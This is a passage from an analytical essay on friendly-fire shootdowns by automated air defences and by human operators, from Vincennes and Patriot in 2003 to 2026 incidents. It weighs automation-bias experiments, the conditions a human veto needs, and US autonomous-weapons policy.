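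He had "genuinely no idea" how anyone could make this mistake, unless a ground controller had directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the F-15Es as enemies and the pilot then saw what he expected to see. Newdick finds it highly improbable that a pilot would make the same error three times at close range, which is right if the three identifications were independent. If the pilot had already decided, or been told, that the whole formation was Iranian, a single mistake would account for all three shots.

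Real Iranian aircraft made such a mistake easier. CENTCOM said that Iranian aircraft were attacking at the time, and a Qatari fighter shot down two Iranian bombers that week. In June, three men whom Iranian state television presented as F-5 pilots claimed that their low-level raid on an American base in Kuwait had caused the confusion. Binnie reports the claim but does not confirm it, and the men had an interest in taking credit. Newdick also mentions another pilot's suggestion that the Kuwaiti might have fired deliberately, which would mean that this was not an identification error, but Newdick finds that hard to believe.

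### "Incorrect targeting"

On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected and was in good condition. Two days later CENTCOM said that another American aircraft had caused the loss through "incorrect targeting" after Iranian forces launched drones and missiles towards shipping and American forces in the area.

The finding is preliminary, according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). In the Associated Press report *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, Toropin (2026) quotes CENTCOM as saying that a full investigation is still under way. An unnamed American official told him that American forces had fired on the F-16. *Pentagon Drops Term ‘Friendly Fire’ After US Fighter Jet Goes Down* (Frank, 2026) reports that CENTCOM had not said this publicly or identified the other aircraft.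 What that aircraft's crew saw and what they thought the F-16 was are unknown, so the case cannot yet count as evidence for or against human identification.

The same day, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, announced that the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting." He argued that there is nothing friendly about such incidents and that service members deserve accurate terms.

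The new phrase is not clearly more accurate than the old one, though the old one is odd. It suggests that the crew misdirected the weapon, but Gettysburg's missile went where the crew sent it. The crew had misidentified the target. The phrase fits Lieutenant White's death even worse if Hawley is right that the battery fired at a ghost track, because in that case nobody had targeted White's aircraft. The new phrase also omits whose side the victim was on, which is the one fact "friendly fire" conveyed.

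### The cases side by side

The table compares the shootdowns by what the equipment indicated, what people believed and who decided to fire.

| Case | What the equipment showed | What people believed | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | A climbing aircraft, with altitude hard to read | A descending fighter | The ship's captain |
| Black Hawks, 1994 | No usable IFF reply | Iraqi helicopters, after a visual pass | The pilots |
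| Tornado, 2003 | The symbol for an anti-radiation missile | An anti-radiation missile | The battery's crew |
| F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile, from several batteries | A ballistic missile | The computer, after an order to ready the launchers |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Unknown contacts, with IFF faulty | A cruise missile | The ship's captain |
| F-15Es, 2026 | Not public | Not public; presumably Iranian aircraft | Probably one Kuwaiti pilot |
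| F-16, 2026 (preliminary) | Not public | Not public | Not public |

In both Patriot cases, a computer mislabeled the aircraft, but people can misidentify a target without a false label. The Vincennes crew misidentified theirs despite having correct data, and the F-15 pilots did so while looking at the target.

IFF problems played a part in most of the cases with a published explanation, but the problem was different each time. On Vincennes, an operator attributed another aircraft's reply to the airliner. The Black Hawks gave no usable reply, the Tornado gave none, and Gettysburg could not reliably display the replies it received. In each case, people treated weak evidence as strong. Closer human control does not correct that by itself, because the person in control may be unable to tell that the evidence is weak.

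People were also expecting an attack in nearly every case, but this is less informative than it looks because crews seldom fire missiles otherwise. The same expectation would appear in almost any list of shootdowns, including correct ones.

The comparison applies differently to the two aircraft shot down in 2003. The crew that shot down the Tornado had already made the decision to fire, so closer control would have required an independent identification of the target, not just manual firing. Gettysburg's captain had more people and more kinds of information than that crew, and he was wrong too. White's case supports human control more strongly. If the tactical director only wanted the launchers ready, a system that waited for his approval would not have fired at that moment. He might still have deliberately approved the shot seconds later, since his display showed a missile about to land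 on Echo Battery.

### What happens when researchers control the aid?

Comparing shootdowns can't isolate the effect of a machine's advice because they differ in too many other ways, but experiments can isolate it by varying only the advice.

An early study concerned soldiers on the ground, who can carry a device that queries another soldier's transponder. The device indicates "friend" if it gets a reply and "unknown" if it does not. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) had 24 people do a simulated identification task with and without such a device. They varied how reliable the device was and told only half of the participants its reliability.

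The researchers measured reliance through response bias, which in signal detection theory is how readily somebody calls a target an enemy when unsure, as distinct from how well they can tell enemies from friends. People should become readier to shoot when the aid answers "unknown" if that answer nearly always means an enemy, but not if it often means a friend with a dead transponder. Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their bias more appropriately than those who had to work it out from experience. Reliance correlated with trust in the aid's answers but not with beliefs about its reliability, so knowing the reliability did not fully determine how much participants relied on the aid.

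The recommendation to tell users how reliable the aid is makes sense, but it is harder to follow in a war, because the reliability of an "unknown" response depends on how rare enemies are, as it did with Patriot's missile label. Suppose a quarter of friendly transponders fail and no enemy ever replies. In an exercise where half the targets are hostile, 80 per cent of "unknown" targets are hostile. If only one target in a hundred is hostile, the figure falls to about 4 per cent, and an operator who had learned the 80 per cent figure in training would greatly overestimate the chance that an "unknown" target was an enemy.

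Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a far larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could revise their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Horowitz and Kahn looked for automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting advice because it comes from a machine.

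People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little competence overrate themselves. Task difficulty, participants' confidence and whether the adviser was described as highly competent also affected the results.

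A short course on what an automated system can do might therefore make operators more likely to defer to it than no course at all. That fits the Patriot crews, who had brief training and trusted the system firmly, but the participants were members of the public who looked at pictures and were not under fire. Knowing about AI in general is also different from knowing how one radar's software fails.

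In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024), participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or as civilians or allies. They then had to identify an unmarked image from memory and decide whether to fire at it. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their judgement in most cases, and their accuracy fell.

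A made-up example shows how much harm such an adviser can do. Suppose somebody is right 70 per cent of the time alone, the robot disagrees with them half the time, and they switch to its answer in 60 per cent of those disagreements. Their accuracy falls to 58 per cent. The person still formally makes every decision, but loses some of the benefit of their own judgement by deferring to the robot.

This is the best experimental support for having people identify a target before they see the computer's answer. But it is limited, because a random adviser is much less accurate than Patriot, which recognised Iraq's ballistic missiles well. When an adviser is usually right, people who ignore it make more mistakes overall, even though they avoid some of the adviser's worst mistakes.

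None of these three experiments reproduced the situation of 2003, in which an aid with a good record handled badly a kind of target that its users had not seen it fail on before. In the experiments, random errors were scattered across all the targets, so participants could discover them as they went along. Patriot's error was concentrated in one rare combination, a descending jet with no IFF reply, so a crew could have worked with the system for months without seeing it.

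### The shootdowns that did not happen

A list of accidents contains only the errors that nobody caught, so on its own it can't show how good operators are at catching them. If a system makes N dangerous mistakes and its operators stop a share c of them, the number of accidents is N × (1 − c). We would expect two accidents if the system made two mistakes and the operators stopped neither, but also if it made 200 and they stopped 99 per cent.

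Any estimate of how often Patriot crews caught false missile tracks depends heavily on how the few publicly known cases are counted. Public accounts of the war describe about 19 false tracks. The batteries fired at three and held fire on 16, a success rate of about 84 per cent. But 15 of those 16 appeared on one battery's display at the same time, and its crew had just learned to distrust the system. If those 15 count as one occasion, the batteries held fire on only two of five occasions. Most of this information comes only from Riggs's sources.

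Similarly, the third aircraft that Gettysburg targeted appears in the investigation because the ship had fired at two others. If the crew had held fire on all three, the Navy would have had no shootdown to investigate and probably no report to release.

The same gap affects the human errors in the table, which came out of an unknown number of identifications, most of them presumably correct. Nobody has published how many returning jets Aegis crews recognised in the Red Sea, or how many aircraft Kuwaiti pilots intercepted and left alone. For Patriot, the 41,000 coalition flights of 2003 provide a rough denominator. Without one for human identification, nobody can tell from these cases whether people or machines have the lower error rate.

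Holding fire can also cause deaths. If a crew had held fire on a real missile because they suspected it was a friendly aircraft, the deaths would have counted as enemy action, as they did on Stark. A fair comparison would present the same tracks, including both real missiles and friendly aircraft, to crews who see the software's label, crews who don't, and the software alone. Militaries record many of the tracks such a test would need, but they rarely publish them.

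## Can a human supervisor protect against automated errors in unfamiliar conditions?

Nobody can yet tell whether people or machines make fewer identification errors, but the usual argument for human supervision does not depend on the answer. A supervisor could be worse than the software at identifying aircraft and still be worth having, as long as they stop its mistakes without also stopping too many correct shots. The argument runs roughly as follows:

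1. Automated systems tend to fail in conditions that their designers did not build or test them for.
2. People adapt to unfamiliar conditions better than software does.
3. A person who supervises the system and can veto its actions will use that adaptability when the system fails.
4. So a person with a veto will catch most of those failures.

The Patriot shootdowns broadly fit the claim that automated systems fail in unfamiliar conditions, although not every failure was new. If Scharre is right that testing had already shown Patriot mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, the Army could have known about the problem without relying on a supervisor in Kuwait to discover it.

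Whether people adapt better than software depends on how they were trained. Hawley writes that drill leaves operators "brittle in the same sense that the system's control algorithms are brittle". Soldiers who have practised only on correct labels may cope with a wrong one no better than the software does. People can adapt quickly, as Echo Battery's crew did when they held fire on 15 supposed missiles the day after White's death. But they doubted the display only after a shootdown, which a safeguard should have prevented.

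The case most weakens the assumption that supervisors can adapt when the software makes an error. The conditions that cause the error can also deprive a supervisor of the information needed to correct it, as the Tornado's broken transponder did.

Supervision can therefore seem much more effective in testing than it is in war. Suppose that operators catch 90 per cent of the software's errors in familiar situations and 10 per cent in unfamiliar ones. If 95 per cent of the errors in a test occur in familiar situations, the operators will catch 86 per cent of all errors in the test. If only 20 per cent of the errors in a war occur in familiar situations, they will catch 26 per cent of all errors in the war.

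### What does a veto need?

To stop a wrong launch, a supervisor has to doubt the system's classification of the target, find evidence against it, decide, and act in time. This requires a reason to expect error, information that does not come from the classifier, enough time, authority to intervene, and practice on unfamiliar cases.

A reason to expect error matters because it affects how much the supervisor learns from any check. In the language of probability:

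odds that the label is false after the check = odds before the check × L

Two crews could see the same evidence and reasonably reach different decisions if they disagree about how often missile labels are false. Suppose that an outside radar report is 20 times as likely if the target is a friendly aircraft as it is if the target is a real missile. For operators who think that one missile label in 100 is false, the report raises the chance of a false label to about 17 per cent. For operators who think that one in five is false, the same report raises it to about 83 per cent.

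If a check uses evidence that is not independent of the evidence already used, the likelihood ratio L is close to 1 and the check changes almost nothing. A second query to the Tornado's dead transponder was such a check.

The supervisor also has to be able to read the information quickly. Ding describes an argument over this in the 1970s, during the development of Aegis. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the manufacturer who had served on ships with Aegis's forerunners, wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, and he recalls "literally screaming" at his boss about it. The Navy fielded Aegis without the indicator, which might have shown the crew of the Vincennes that the airliner was climbing.

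Extra time helps a crew only if something can change while they wait. Waiting would probably have helped the crew that shot down the Tornado. The British inquiry thought the computer would have reclassified the track as the aircraft's flight path changed. After the launch at White's aircraft, the tactical director had about 10 seconds, and his display still showed a missile.

A director has to know what an order will do to exercise authority over it. If he does not realise that readying a launcher will cause it to fire, he cannot properly use his power to withhold the order.

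Practice is the hardest of the five to provide. Hawley wants training built around "tough cases", but he also warns that extreme situations, where people most need to intervene, are the hardest to reproduce in a simulator. A case also stops being unfamiliar once a crew has practised it. For truly new errors, training can at most teach habits, such as asking what else would produce the same symbol.

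A veto can fail if any one of these is missing. If each were present 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five would be present only 33 per cent of the time. The table gives scores for the two shootdowns and for Alpha Battery's decision not to fire at the second F/A-18.

| Condition | Tornado: the battery's crew | White's F/A-18: the tactical director | Second F/A-18: Alpha Battery |
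|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to expect error | Missing; the Army had trained them to trust the system | Partly met; ghost tracks were common, but this one looked different | Partly met, for the same reason |
| Independent information | Mostly missing; no data link and no transponder reply | Missing; the AWACS track reportedly did not reach him | Partly met; officers interpreted the flight data themselves |
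| Time | Doubtful; about a minute, according to the Ministry of Defence | Seconds before the order, and about 10 seconds after launch | Met; the battery was further from the front |
| Authority | Met | Met formally, but he may not have known that his order would cause a launch | Partly met; the crew had orders to launch but waited |
| Practice on unfamiliar cases | Missing | Not public; probably missing | Not public; probably missing |

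Authority was the only condition clearly met by the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. The director also had authority, at least formally. Giving either the crew or the director more authority would have helped little.

The main difference between Alpha's officers and the director seems to be that the officers had more time, which they used to look at the data. One case is weak evidence that time matters most, and the captain of the Vincennes fired at an airliner despite having almost four minutes.

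### Train the supervisor, trust the machine or restrict its use?

Hawley thinks that an automated system with a badly trained crew is fully automated in practice, and he is no longer sure what adequate training would be for this kind of job. He places Patriot on what the design researcher Donald Norman called the "dangerous middle ground" of automation. Its software is not reliable enough to work without people, but people are poor at stepping in when it fails.

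He nonetheless accepts near-autonomous operation against a saturation attack, in which many ballistic missiles arrive together. Operators who insist on checking everything could be overwhelmed, and he thinks trusting the machine too little is a mistake, as is trusting it too much. Bertuccelli estimates that each check takes 10 to 60 seconds, so if 20 missiles arrived at once, an officer who spent three minutes only on checking would get through between 3 and 18 of them. Few of the missile labels would be false in such an attack, because real missiles would be so common.

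These two views are compatible if the important human decision is when to use automatic mode, rather than whether to stop each shot. Commanders can make that decision over hours or days, with intelligence about the enemy and a list of friendly flights. Hawley calls this prudent use, and says trust in automation should grow gradually with experience and is always specific to a situation. The confidence crews earned against Scuds in 1991 should not have carried over automatically to anti-radiation missiles in 2003.

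Montgomery (2019), a US Navy commander, takes nearly the opposite view of the danger. Her Naval War College paper, *Trust in the Machine*, argues that Pentagon policy wrongly assumes that there will be time for human judgement and that this judgement will be better than the machine's. In her invented example, the captain of an American destroyer in the South China Sea has set Aegis to require permission before firing. Supersonic missiles hit the ship before its defences can stop them, because the crew has less than five seconds after the alarm.

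Montgomery is right that a person can contribute almost nothing in five seconds. But in her story the missiles are real by assumption. If a returning friendly jet had set off the same alarm, the setting that lost the ship would have saved the aircrew. The story therefore shows the harm hesitating can do, but not how often hesitating would be correct.

Montgomery also distinguishes peacetime, when the Navy expects sailors to trust human judgement over the machine, from wartime, when survival requires trusting the machine. Patriot fits this distinction poorly, because its crews were at war and had learned to trust the machine, and this contributed to the deaths of three friendly airmen. Montgomery thought people need to be able to predict a machine's actions and trace how it reaches its decisions, so by her own standards the crews should have trusted Patriot less. The crew that shot down the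 Tornado saw a symbol, with no warning that a missing transponder reply had helped to produce it.

Others prefer to make the error less likely. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions are made at the concept stage, long before anyone operates the system. Better identification, such as a transponder that replies, will protect an aircraft even if the crew have only five seconds. But this approach protects only against failures somebody has anticipated, and a working transponder might not have exposed a ghost track.

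Restricting where and when a system may fire requires less foresight about how it will fail. For example, commanders could have forbidden shots at supposed anti-radiation missiles until there was some sign that Iraqi aircraft were flying. That would have saved the Tornado even if nobody had known about the broken transponder or the overly broad criteria, but it would have left the battery with no defence against a surprise attack on its radar. Scharre's 2016 report on operational risk supports limits of this kind, since he judges the danger of an autonomous weapon partly by how much damage it could do before people regain control.

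The choice between restricting an automated system and supervising it depends largely on whether anyone can foresee the unfamiliar conditions. In 2003 the coalition knew that its own aircraft would vastly outnumber Iraq's missiles, so it could have written rules for that. It was less likely to foresee a false radar track that moved like a ballistic missile. It would be sensible to use restrictions for the conditions that planners foresee and rely on supervisors for the rest, but supervisors would then face the errors they are least prepared for.

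### What does US policy require of the human?

A 1987 US statute that Hawley quotes barred federal agencies from developing command systems that would let strategic missile defences open fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". It applied to defences against ballistic missiles in their boost and post-boost phases, when the rocket is still burning or releasing its warheads. Patriot attacks short-range missiles much later in their flight, so the quoted wording does not seem to cover it. But Hawley says Patriot and similar systems had operated for roughly 20 years under a comparable legal requirement for "positive human control".

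"Affirmative" appears to rule out a veto, since a person who does nothing has not decided anything. Patriot's automatic mode would then not qualify. On a looser reading, the commander makes the affirmative decision by turning on automatic mode, and that decision covers every shot that follows. The difference matters in White's death because a person gave the order that led to the launch, yet nobody had decided to shoot if Hawley is right about what the tactical director intended.

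Hawley complains that nobody clearly defined the requirement for positive human control, and that it had little effect on how developers built air defences or how soldiers used them. Officials could insist that a system met the requirement when this meant little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station".

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is now Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists quotes its definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Patriot in automatic mode meets that definition, but not Hawley's stricter one. Tan (July 2026) wrote in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people still could not agree on what the term meant.

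The Pentagon, which revised the directive in January 2023, says designers must allow the people in charge of a weapon to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use it. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the revision missed a chance to clarify this phrase, which it kept from the 2012 version. The Tornado shootdown supports this objection. The crew looked at the display, queried the track and chose to fire, so they could be said to have exercised judgment, although they had very little information to base it on.

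The revised directive also requires a weapon to have performed reliably "under realistic conditions", which would have been harder for Patriot to meet. Before the war, testers could simulate targets for only one battery at a time. If "realistic" had meant several batteries operating among many friendly aircraft, Patriot could hardly have passed.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons, but it exempts supervised systems that defend manned installations against saturation or time-critical attacks, which is the kind of job Patriot does. The exemption makes sense for a mass missile attack, for the reasons Hawley gives. But it also covers time-critical attacks that are not mass attacks, and a supervisor with only seconds to act is a weak substitute for a review.

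In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that because AI is changing so fast. The deadline was 3 September, so the 2023 wording may be out of date. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported in June that the directive had no specific testing protocols for AI.

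*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, instead of looking only at the drone or missile that does the damage. This would suit the Patriot case well, because the interceptors went where the system sent them and the errors were in how the system tracked and labeled aircraft.

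Nguyen and Horowitz point out in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum also makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for the use of AI. Commanders are in the best position to restrict a system quickly, as they did after White's death. But the chain of command kept most of its findings on the 2003 shootdowns secret, which makes it hard for others to learn from them.

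Congress has considered writing some of this into law. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision by Senator Mark Kelly to keep people in authority over lethal force, and *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that a committee approved rules on the subject. Another provision, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* (U.S. Congress), covers notice of exceptions to the directive. Guaranteeing human authority would be valuable if nobody could otherwise stop a machine, but both Patriot crews already had authority, and a law is much less able to guarantee that crews have good information.

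Policy also needs people to enforce it. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that some of the Pentagon's AI projects, including weapons, did not closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The office responsible for overseeing them had filled three of its 10 posts as of February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

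### How far does the case apply to learned classifiers?

Patriot's software in 2003 applied criteria that people had written. A learned classifier's criteria come from training data and usually take the form of millions or billions of numbers that nobody can read as a list of rules.

Ding thinks the older cases are still a good foundation for understanding military AI, because soldiers will again be using software that someone else developed. He chose navigation, planning and weapons control systems partly because militaries could build AI into weapons in similar ways. His argument is sound for everything outside the classifier itself. An operator who gets a confident label and no reasons for it is in much the same position whether a programmer wrote the criteria or a computer learned them. Two batteries running copies of one learned model could also make the same mistake, so their agreement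 would be as misleading as it was near Karbala.

The lesson of White's death may apply even more directly. If the track was a ghost that moved like a ballistic missile, the classifier labelled it correctly given its data, but the data were wrong. A better classifier of either kind would have made the same mistake unless it could recognise interference.

The Tornado case is a poorer guide to learned classifiers, because engineers could inspect Patriot's criteria. They could have worked out which flight paths would lead Patriot to classify an aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, checked whether a descending jet's path was among them, and narrowed the criteria. With a learned classifier, testers generally have to look for such errors by trying many inputs, and fixing one may mean retraining and retesting the model. Its errors may also follow no pattern that a person would expect. An instructor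 can warn a Patriot crew that a fast jet descending towards the radar may look like a missile, but there may be no equally simple warning about a learned model.

Learned systems have some advantages. They can use many more features than a programmer would think to include, and developers can retrain them on recordings from the current war if those recordings have reliable labels. Two friendly-fire shootdowns in 41,000 flights would have provided very few examples to learn from, although recordings of the many returning jets that Patriot tracked without incident would also have been useful. Some models estimate their own confidence, which could help an operator decide when to look more closely. But a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer when the input is unlike its training data, so these estimates are least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, when the operator most needs them.

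Learned classifiers may make a human check easier or harder, depending on the sensor. If the computer labels a vehicle in a clear photograph, the operator can look at the photograph and judge it independently, which a Patriot crew could not do with a radar track. But the Pentagon projects in the October audit included AI for defeating camouflage, according to Eisner. Such a system is most useful when it finds what a person cannot see. An operator who looks at the same image and sees only trees cannot tell a hidden tank from a false alarm, and would need another sensor or knowledge of who is in the area to make good use of a veto.
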